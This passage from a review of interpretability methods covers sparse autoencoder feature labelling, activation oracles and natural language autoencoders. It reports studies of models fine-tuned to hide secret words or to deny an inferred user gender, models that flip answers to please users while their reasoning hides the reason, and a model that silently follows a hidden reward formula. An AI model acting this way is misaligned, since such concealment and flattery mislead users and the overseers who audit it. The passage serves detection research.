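The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same loss for an image model, with averages in place of sums. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

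The penalty favours descriptions with a small total activation, which can differ from natural ones. Suppose the network adds a direction m to the hidden state for every text about mathematics, and also a direction a if the text is about algebra. The two directions are at right angles and have length one. An SAE with one feature for each direction describes an algebra text with two activations of 1, a total of 2. But if the second feature points along m + a instead, it can rebuild the same state alone with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The "mathematics" feature then fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. Researchers call this problem feature absorption, and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) explain it with the same pair of concepts in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

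Kim and colleagues describe a real case that looks similar. One feature seemed to fire on every word starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state". Another fired only on "state". Each feature had a reasonable label, and an expert noticed the odd boundary only when comparing the two.

Barez and colleagues also list instability as a known problem with SAEs, since two training runs from different random starting points can produce different features. A feature is therefore partly a product of the SAE, so finding one is weaker evidence about the network than finding a neuron, which is part of the network itself.

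### How a feature gets its name

Features are numbered but unlabelled after training. To label one, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of text and looks for what the passages that activate the feature most strongly have in common. Because each SAE has thousands of features, a language model usually does this. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Bills and colleagues introduced automatic labelling for single neurons in 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to SAE features the same year, and later work scaled it to millions of features.

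A second model, the scorer, then tests the label. Kim and colleagues use a detection score, for which the scorer reads the label and a set of passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. For their fuzzing score, some words in the passages are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fired on the marked words. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both. In an older method, the scorer predicts the activation at every word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

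Many labels are never rigorously tested. *SAGE* (2025) criticises single-pass labelling methods for this, and instead has an AI agent propose several labels for a feature, test them on the SAE and revise them.

### Three labels for the same examples

If a feature's twenty most activating passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits every passage, but so do "San Francisco landmarks" and "famous red structures". To choose between them, a researcher needs texts for which the labels predict different activations, rather than more passages about the bridge.

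| New text | "Golden Gate Bridge" | "San Francisco landmarks" | "Famous red structures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of the prison on Alcatraz | No | Fires | No |
| Repainting the Forth Bridge in Scotland | No | No | Fires |
| A visit to the Eiffel Tower | No | No | No |

If the feature fires on all three texts, all three labels are wrong, and a label like "tourist sights" might be better. The feature could also respond only to the words "Golden Gate". It would then fire on a text about Golden Gate Park but not on a description of the bridge that leaves out its name.

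The usual scores can miss these differences. Suppose the feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the scorer has to separate 50 passages that activate it from 50 random ones. Random passages rarely mention Alcatraz or the Forth Bridge, so a scorer would get everything right with any of the three labels. If we replace the random passages with 25 about Alcatraz and 25 about the Forth Bridge, "Golden Gate Bridge" still gets 100%, but the other two labels drop to 75%.

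Weak activations are another source of error. The feature might fire on 1,000 passages in the collection, strongly on 50 about the bridge and weakly on 950 about other places in San Francisco. The top twenty passages would then all be about the bridge, but the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be right for only 5% of the passages where the feature fires. Someone who relied on the label whenever the feature fired would usually be wrong.

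Someone who chooses a label for a feature after looking at examples can nearly always find one that fits, so the fit is weak evidence that the label is correct. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also yield features that look interpretable. A label can be tested by using it to make predictions about texts that weren't used to choose it.

### An illusion in BERT

Researchers ran into this problem before they applied SAEs to language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which individual BERT neurons appeared to encode a single simple concept but in fact encoded something far more complex. The apparent concept could change when the sentences came from another dataset, which can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same neuron.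 The same was true of linear combinations of neurons, so switching from neurons to directions did not solve the problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the datasets. Each common dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so a feature's top examples can share a theme that comes from the dataset. In a collection of Californian travel guides, for example, the top passages for a feature that responds to red bridges would probably all be about San Francisco. They recommended testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

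Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate the concepts mixed together in single neurons, and the evidence suggests they do so to some extent. But the labels for SAE features still usually come from the examples that activate each feature most strongly, so the same illusion can occur.

### Labels on weak activations and new texts

Recent studies have tested labels more thoroughly. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores:

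- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label. Do they activate the feature more than random texts do?
- Responsiveness: among natural texts with both strong and weak activations, do those that contain the concept activate the feature more?
- Purity: does the feature respond strongly only to this concept?
- Faithfulness: does changing the feature's activation make the network write about the concept more often?

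They applied the scores to 1,000 random features from each of two SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, with labels from their own improved procedure.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
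| Neuronpedia, 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Clarity is 0 if texts that fit a feature's label activate the feature no more than random texts do, and 1 if the two groups separate completely. Ignoring ties, a feature with a clarity of 0.43 is more active on a fitting text than on a random one about 72% of the time. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". This label is close enough to recognise the feature's top examples, but too imprecise to produce new sentences that activate it.

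*SAEExplainer* (2026) found similar mistakes. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labeled "third-person singular verbs," responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

When a text fits the label but the feature doesn't fire, the problem could be in either the label or the feature. Tian and colleagues tested features without using their labels. They showed a language model fifteen passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and measured what share of the new passages also activated it, which they call the feature's sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

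To check that the new passages were similar to the originals, human judges compared them without knowing which had activated the feature. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had not activated it as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had. So in most cases where the feature did not activate, it should have.

These results also mean that about 94% of the well-labelled features fired on more than half of the new passages. However, Tian and colleagues had first excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs, which had a million each. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider.

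Kim and colleagues tried to estimate how many features in an entire SAE have good labels. Using software, three experts each gave a final category to about a hundred of the 16,384 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. By this method, they judged 45–51% of the features well explained and attributed most of the others to noise, meaning that the feature's examples had no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough, because they depend mostly on the classifier. On a reference set of 233 features, the classifier's categories scored only 0.23–0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts' own categories scored 0.60–0.65. The reference set is also not an independent standard, because one of the researchers made it with help from a language model.

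More worryingly, when Kim and colleagues relied on automatic scores alone, a simple minimum-score rule classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. The set contained many hard cases, so the rate over the whole SAE could be lower.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses several of these problems. Two language models write labels from the top examples plus five from each quartile of activation, then test each other's labels on passages from separate articles. Some of these passages are harder negatives, where the labelled feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction fires. In the Golden Gate example, these might include the passages about Alcatraz.

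### What makes a feature fire and what it does

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires without describing what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the network wrote more about war. Together, the sentences and the output suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only one of them would miss either the effect on the output or the business context.

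One experiment tested labels on the output side by amplifying a feature while the network continued a few open-ended prompts, then doing the same with two other features. A language model then had to match the label to one of the three sets of texts. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, it chose the right set 49% of the time when labels were based on the texts that activate the feature most, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the words the feature promotes did better, reaching 57% when those words were found by applying the unembedding directly to the feature's direction, much like the logit lens. Labels based on top-activating texts were usually better on a second test, describing when the feature fires. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

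The faithfulness scores from Puri and colleagues suggest a larger gap. If R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share that changing the feature's activation can produce, then faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀). For example, if the share rises from 5% to 20%, the score is about 0.16, close to the averages in the table. But a low score doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because the measure cannot detect a feature that suppresses its concept.

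*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies features on a task in which GPT-2, a small model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". Some features responded far more strongly to one name than to the others, which makes them easy to label. Ablating one of these features lowered the matching name's logit by 0.7, while the correct name's average lead over the other name was 3.73 logits. After fifteen of them were ablated at once, the model still preferred the correct name on 98% of prompts. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features often fired as before but had much weaker effects. So even a label that correctly predicts a feature's activations on new text may not predict its influence there. These results come from one task on one small model, and larger networks may differ.

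### Known concepts and entangled effects

A label is hard to judge when nobody knows what the feature should respond to. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating sentences from a grammar that fixed four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two values occurred together, and in some training sets they made positive sentences much more likely to be about science. They trained several types of SAE on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with linear probes.

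Each method's score was the highest correlation between a concept and any single feature, averaged over the concepts. Probes usually scored much higher than SAEs, at least until the correlation between the concepts reached 0.9. Most methods' scores fell as the concepts became more correlated. One type of SAE, which learns from the differences between paired sentences, kept a steady score even when two concepts always occurred together.

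Most features helped to predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features.

One might expect that changing a feature tied to a single concept would change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the final layer to measure the changes in all four concepts. They defined selectivity as

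selectivity = |change in the intended concept| / Σ|changes in the other concepts|

The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one, but that total covers many alternatives. If each value, such as "past" or "science", counts separately, there are seven to nine alternatives, and a typical unintended change is about half as large as the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, but even the best types of SAE had measurable effects on unrelated concepts. The pattern was similar whether the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9.

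When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate changes (R² of at least 0.98), so these side effects did not come from interactions between features. Effects can add up this way even when each feature changes more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 3 and "science" by 1, changing both raises each concept by 4.

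Correlations with known concepts would therefore have been misleading about what these features do. However, the experiment used artificial sentences and activations far above the normal range, and the probes measured hidden states instead of generated text. Some side effects could also reflect real connections that the network has learned. For instance, if scientific prose is rarely enthusiastic, making a text more scientific should reduce its positive sentiment.

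### Finding what nobody thought to test

If the concept is known in advance, an SAE is often the wrong tool. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) selected one SAE feature per class to detect known labels and compared it with one coordinate from a simpler linear decomposition. The coordinate did better in all 18 settings, by margins from almost nothing to 0.18 in AUROC. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for concepts that researchers can specify.

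The argument for SAEs is that researchers often cannot specify the concept in advance. *SAEVerbalizer* points out that searching for predefined concepts depends on human hypotheses about what to look for and how to define it. Probably no one would have trained a probe for "Hates" in film titles or for things under someone's belt. The SAEs found both without anyone specifying them, although the first labels were wrong. Features can also lead to better probes, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can collect labelled examples and test how well a probe detects it.

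Predictions based on a post-hoc label can also succeed. Texts written to fit the corrected label for the Dart feature activated it strongly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied features that had seemed dead because no known text activated them. They had no top examples to work from, so they based the labels on the words that each feature promotes in the output. They then used these labels to find texts that activated some of the features.

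## Language models trained to answer questions about hidden states

A probe returns a class, a lens returns a list of words, and an SAE returns a set of numbered features. A person still has to put these results into sentences. Several methods instead insert a hidden state into a language model and have the model describe it or answer questions about it.

### Inserting a state into another prompt

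Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, do this without any training. To read the state at "Jordan", a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the state at "Jordan" after some layer.
2. Start a second run on a prompt with a placeholder, such as "X plays the sport of".
3. At a chosen layer of the second run, replace the state at "X" with the saved one.
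4. Let the run continue and read what the model writes.

Researchers can ask different questions about a state by changing the second prompt. They can use "Tell me facts about X" to get a description, or a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs ("cat → cat; hat → hat; X →") to find which word the state encodes. The logit lens is the special case in which the saved state goes straight to the last layer. The second run can use a different model if the researchers first learn a map between the two models' states.

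This method beat linear probes on six of twelve tasks that required extracting a fact from a hidden state, and did about as well on five others. It also shows roughly how the model's interpretation of a name changes across layers. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method described "Great Britain" in early layers, then "the Great Depression", and finally the king.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. If the saved state encodes only the name "Michael Jordan", the rest of the second run can retrieve his sport as it would for any other prompt, and the model then writes "basketball" even though the saved state did not contain that fact. The method does exclude help from the rest of the original prompt, because the researcher transfers only one state.

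Models don't normally encounter hidden states from another run, so they may handle them badly. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, fine-tunes the reading model to answer questions about them. Barez and colleagues describe its training data as triplets of hidden states, a question and an answer. The states come from a prompt that sets some attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. A separate language model writes the prompt, the question and the answer.

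### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on much broader data, with the aim that they should answer any question about a hidden state. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, the target. To ask about three states from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt like this:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

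The three question marks after the layer number are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, one saved state is added at each of them:

h′_i = h_i + ‖h_i‖ v_i / ‖v_i‖

Here h_i is the oracle's own state at placeholder i, and v_i is the saved state. The formula rescales v_i to the length of h_i, so the oracle receives the direction of each saved state but not its length.

Training then adjusts the oracle's weights to make the correct answer more likely. The roughly one million examples come from three sources:

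- 64,000 LatentQA questions about the instructions the target was following
- 336,000 yes/no questions based on seven classification datasets, for example whether a review is positive or a statement true
- 600,000 passages of web text and chat, for which the oracle has to write the words just before or just after the saved states

Predicting nearby text needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many of these examples as they like. For Qwen3-8B, the full training run took about ten hours on a single GPU.

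In the main tests, the oracle had to supply information that the prompt did not contain. In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues took the hidden states from a prompt that demanded the word and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For copies that had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying it, the oracle named the right gender 97% of the time. For models that followed a hidden instruction in their prompt, it recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the logit lens. Prompting the model in the right way worked better than either.

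In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and those of the original model. An AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about, and scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 means the agent found the general topic, such as risky financial advice. Most of the fine-tuned models behaved normally outside that topic, so a higher score may not have been possible.

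The oracles' training included no hidden states from fine-tuned models, which makes these results more impressive. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often give wrong answers and were not trained to express uncertainty.

### Right answers from the text or from memory

Suppose an oracle reads the states from "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and predicts that the model will output "basketball". The oracle may have found the sport in the states, or it may have recovered the words of the prompt and answered the question as any language model would. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls the second case text inversion. The training encourages it, since well over half of the examples reward the oracle for reproducing nearby text.

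The oracle's own knowledge is a second confound. Because the oracle is a copy of the target, it has also stored Jordan's sport and can retrieve it from the name alone. It can also infer things that the target has not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to report demographics might combine the clues itself and answer "Irish".

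*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such readers provide anything that the input text does not. It first used six sets of facts from earlier benchmarks, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. For Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA reader averaged 64%, and so did the plain model given only the prompt text. For Ministral-8B, the plain model did better than the reader, 68% to 61%.

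Equal scores don't prove that the reader relied on the text. To test whether it could have, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from their hidden states, then had plain Llama answer from the reconstructions. Llama again averaged 64%. These benchmarks therefore cannot distinguish a reader that finds the target's knowledge in the states from one that only recovers the prompt.

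A better test needs facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In one of the three versions of this dataset, called PersonaQA, the attributes suited the names, and the LatentQA reader got 72% of the countries right. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and the reader got 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes, which the target trained on the shuffled version had never seen, more often than the shuffled ones that target had learned, so the reader was apparently guessing from the names.

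In the version where the attributes were invented too, the reader scored zero on everything. This result is harder to interpret, because the reader would have had to write a word it had never seen to answer correctly.

Li and colleagues then also trained the reader on invented people, and its accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute. But a reader trained this way scored between 12% and 45% even when the target had learned nothing about these people, so the scores are hardly evidence of what the target knew. Guessing may explain part of both results, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

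Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled dataset and got somewhat better results. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The low scores may not be due entirely to the oracles. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of direct questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no versions, so their hidden states may not have firmly encoded the facts.

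### Tests on safety-relevant tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tried the public Qwen3 oracles on three tasks designed so that recovering nearby text would not help:

- Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model writes any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- Detect that a model has changed its answer to please the user, when its written reasoning defends the new answer and never mentions the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
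- Say what a model is confused about when a logic puzzle lacks a necessary piece of information. The oracle could not identify it.

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks. Outside these tasks, many of their answers were too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for details, the oracles confidently gave made-up ones.

These failures count against the oracles as ready-made tools, but they don't show that the states contained the information the oracles missed. In the arithmetic example from Gurnee and colleagues, the final answer appeared only in the last layers of Opus 4.5, while the oracles were trained on states from at most 75% of the way through the network. A state from an earlier layer may not contain the answer in a readable form. Similarly, when a model tries to solve an incomplete puzzle, its states may not contain the information that something is missing.

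The oracle did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords from near the point where they took the hidden states. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. It showed some ability on tasks closer to its training, such as predicting neighbouring words, choosing among plausible explanations, and detecting slight steering of the model before it showed in the text.

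### An oracle that fails to name what it encodes

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a failure in the other direction, where information reached the oracle but not its answer. They used copies of Qwen3-8B that had each learned to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. One might expect an oracle trained on states from the "leaf" model to become especially good at finding "leaf". Instead, it became worse. For models trained only to give hints, the oracles recovered the word at these rates:

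| Model whose states the oracle was trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read. It was also specific to the word each oracle was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

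A linear probe on the oracle's own late hidden states still identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence, because each word had its own set of fine-tuned models. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that their probes on those models' states may have distinguished the models rather than the words, and the probe on the oracle's states could have a similar problem. Removing the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18–23 raised the probability of the secret word. This is more convincing, because the increase is hard to explain if the information had never reached the oracle.

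Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the computation that suppresses the word. The oracle may learn to ignore "leaf" because the word has a similar trace in all the training states from the "leaf" model but is hardly ever the correct answer to a training question.

An oracle's failure to name a concept is weaker evidence of absence if the oracle often misses that concept. Suppose a researcher thinks a state is equally likely to encode "leaf" or not, and the oracle never names the word when it is absent. If the oracle names the word 94% of the time when it is present, a failure to name it lowers the probability that it is present from 50% to about 6%. If the rate is 35%, the probability falls only to about 39%. In an actual audit, nobody knows which rate applies to the concept being tested. The experiment used five artificial secrets in one small model, so concepts that an oracle often misses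 may be less common elsewhere, but a researcher cannot assume that there are none.

### Better oracles, and when to trust an answer

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that several of these problems come from the training data. LatentQA's questions are about details of complicated prompts that the states may not encode, so training on them rewards guessing. To replace them, the researchers had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's hidden states on that part. They also trained on text written by the target, gave the oracle states from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted states.

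On AObench, Bauer and colleagues' new set of tests, the full recipe raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers became less vague, and the stronger insertion raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. Further training on narrow tasks never made the oracle outperform a simple linear probe, and they still recommend oracles mainly for open-ended questions.

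They also dispute part of the earlier negative result. On a task of detecting answers changed to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. It nearly always answered "No", but it was less confident in that answer when "Yes" was correct, so its output contained a signal that accuracy did not measure. This signal could still come from the text, if reasoning that defends a predetermined answer reads differently from ordinary reasoning.

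The number of hidden states an oracle receives also matters. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last state and 2.10 with the last fifty. Qwen3-8B scored below 2.10 when it answered from the full text.

A calibrated oracle would be right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Bauer and colleagues tested a simpler way to decide which answers to trust. They asked the same question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On a Taboo task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were correct. Out of 100 items, it keeps about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, but discards about 28 items that a single reply would have answered correctly.

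Agreement among replies helps detect random guessing, but it can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles with a blind spot often remained confident while favouring a wrong word. An oracle that answers from its own knowledge could be just as consistent. The 94.3% figure comes from a single task, and the same level of agreement might correspond to very different accuracy on another.

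### Tests that the text cannot answer

One easy check is to ask the oracle the same question without inserting any states. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this as standard practice, since it shows how much the oracle can guess from the question alone. Li and colleagues suggest finding prompts to which the target and the reader would give different answers, then checking whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the target's states.

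A stronger test keeps the text fixed and changes what the network has learned. For example, a researcher can invent an athlete and fine-tune one copy of the network to learn that he plays tennis and another that he plays golf. The researcher then runs both copies on the same sentence containing his name and asks the same oracle about each set of states. An oracle that relies on the text or on its own knowledge has no basis for answering differently, so on average it can be right at most half the time. The researcher knows the correct answer for each copy, but should also check that the sport can be found in the states at the name. Otherwise a failure might mean only that the copy retrieves the sport later.

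The Taboo test by Karvonen and colleagues comes close to this design. All 20 models received the same prompt, which did not contain the secret word. If each model had a different secret word, an oracle that ignored the differences between the models' hidden states would be right at most 5% of the time on average. The actual oracle was right 21% of the time, which is good evidence that it read something about the secret words from the hidden states.

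## Descriptions judged by whether they reconstruct the hidden state

Researchers can only train an activation oracle on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method without this requirement. One language model describes a hidden state in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. The pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), works much like a sparse autoencoder, but uses a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature activations.

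### From a state to a text and back

The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target, the model whose states it describes. It receives a prompt for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, with the hidden state in place of one token's embedding. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the state came from. It processes the description inside its own prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its state at the last token into an estimate of the original state. Both models work with states rescaled to length one, so an NLA discards a state's length, as an activation oracle does.

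Training minimises the reconstruction error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is a description that the verbalizer writes for the state h, and R(z) is the state that the reconstructor builds from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average state. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing h̄.

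Starting from plain copies of the target didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received a state from a later layer as an embedding and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many texts cut off at random points and asked it which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 saw only the texts, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be tracking, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

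Training then continues with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, the reconstructor rebuilds the state from each, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor is trained at the same time, by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and ended at 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs in the paper, most of which read Anthropic's Claude models. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

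The loss does not require a description to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer ended up producing garbled text while the FVE rose.

### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative during training, using five kinds of question with known answers. One kind concerned traits of a user that a reader could infer from the text, such as gender or occupation. Scores improved for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so its descriptions already conveyed most of this information once it had learned to imitate summaries. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so although they are useful for comparing stages of training, they cannot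 show that an NLA finds anything beyond the text.

The two models could also achieve a high FVE by developing a code, for instance by letting the order of the snippets carry information that no human reader would notice. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE dropped only a little, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but both rewrites also delete information.

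The descriptions contain many confabulations. For ordinary texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge every checkable claim the descriptions made about the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. One NLA description, for example, correctly identified a text as being about Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. But recurrence, like agreement among an oracle's replies, can't rule out a consistent error.

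On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by other methods, as they did when they used NLAs to audit Claude models before release. All these measurements concern claims about the input text. They don't cover claims like "the model is planning a joke", which nobody can check against a transcript.

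### Steering with an edited description

To test whether descriptions have anything to do with the output, the researchers edited them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the state at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original) to the state at the line break:

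h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, meaning the edit was at least half as long as the state, the completions no longer ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is fairly weak evidence about the original description. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the difference may make that word more likely regardless of what the state at the line break encoded. A stricter test replaces the state with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, although there the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. Perhaps the NLA for Opus 4.6 reads the wrong layer, or the plan is spread over several tokens.

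A second edit is more informative. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the state at a single token of the system prompt. They averaged the resulting differences and added the average to that state. Odd answers were more frequent than when a random vector was added instead, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't introduce any odd number into the text, so it can't have worked by making a word from the edited text more likely. As with the swap from "spider" to "ant" in the Jacobian lens experiments, later layers must have used the changed state to produce a different answer.

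Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the state affects the choice, but not that this reveals what the model believes. The added vector may act like a sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. A representation of the instructions, or a mere disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to it in the same way. Without the reward formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, so any vector that weakened the formula's influence could also have had this effect, whether or not it meant "penalty". The behaviour is also brittle. It changes with the size of the reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

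### Identifying a state and misdescribing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can be good enough to single out a state and still say something false about what the state does. They imagine a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and an NLA that describes it in one of three ways:

- It responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.
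- It responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately".
- It responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is estimating the reader's social class.

The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" alone. In that case all three descriptions get the same score, although the first explains the state, the second offers no explanation, and the third is wrong. Intervening on the state could distinguish them. If the first is right, suppressing the state should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly.

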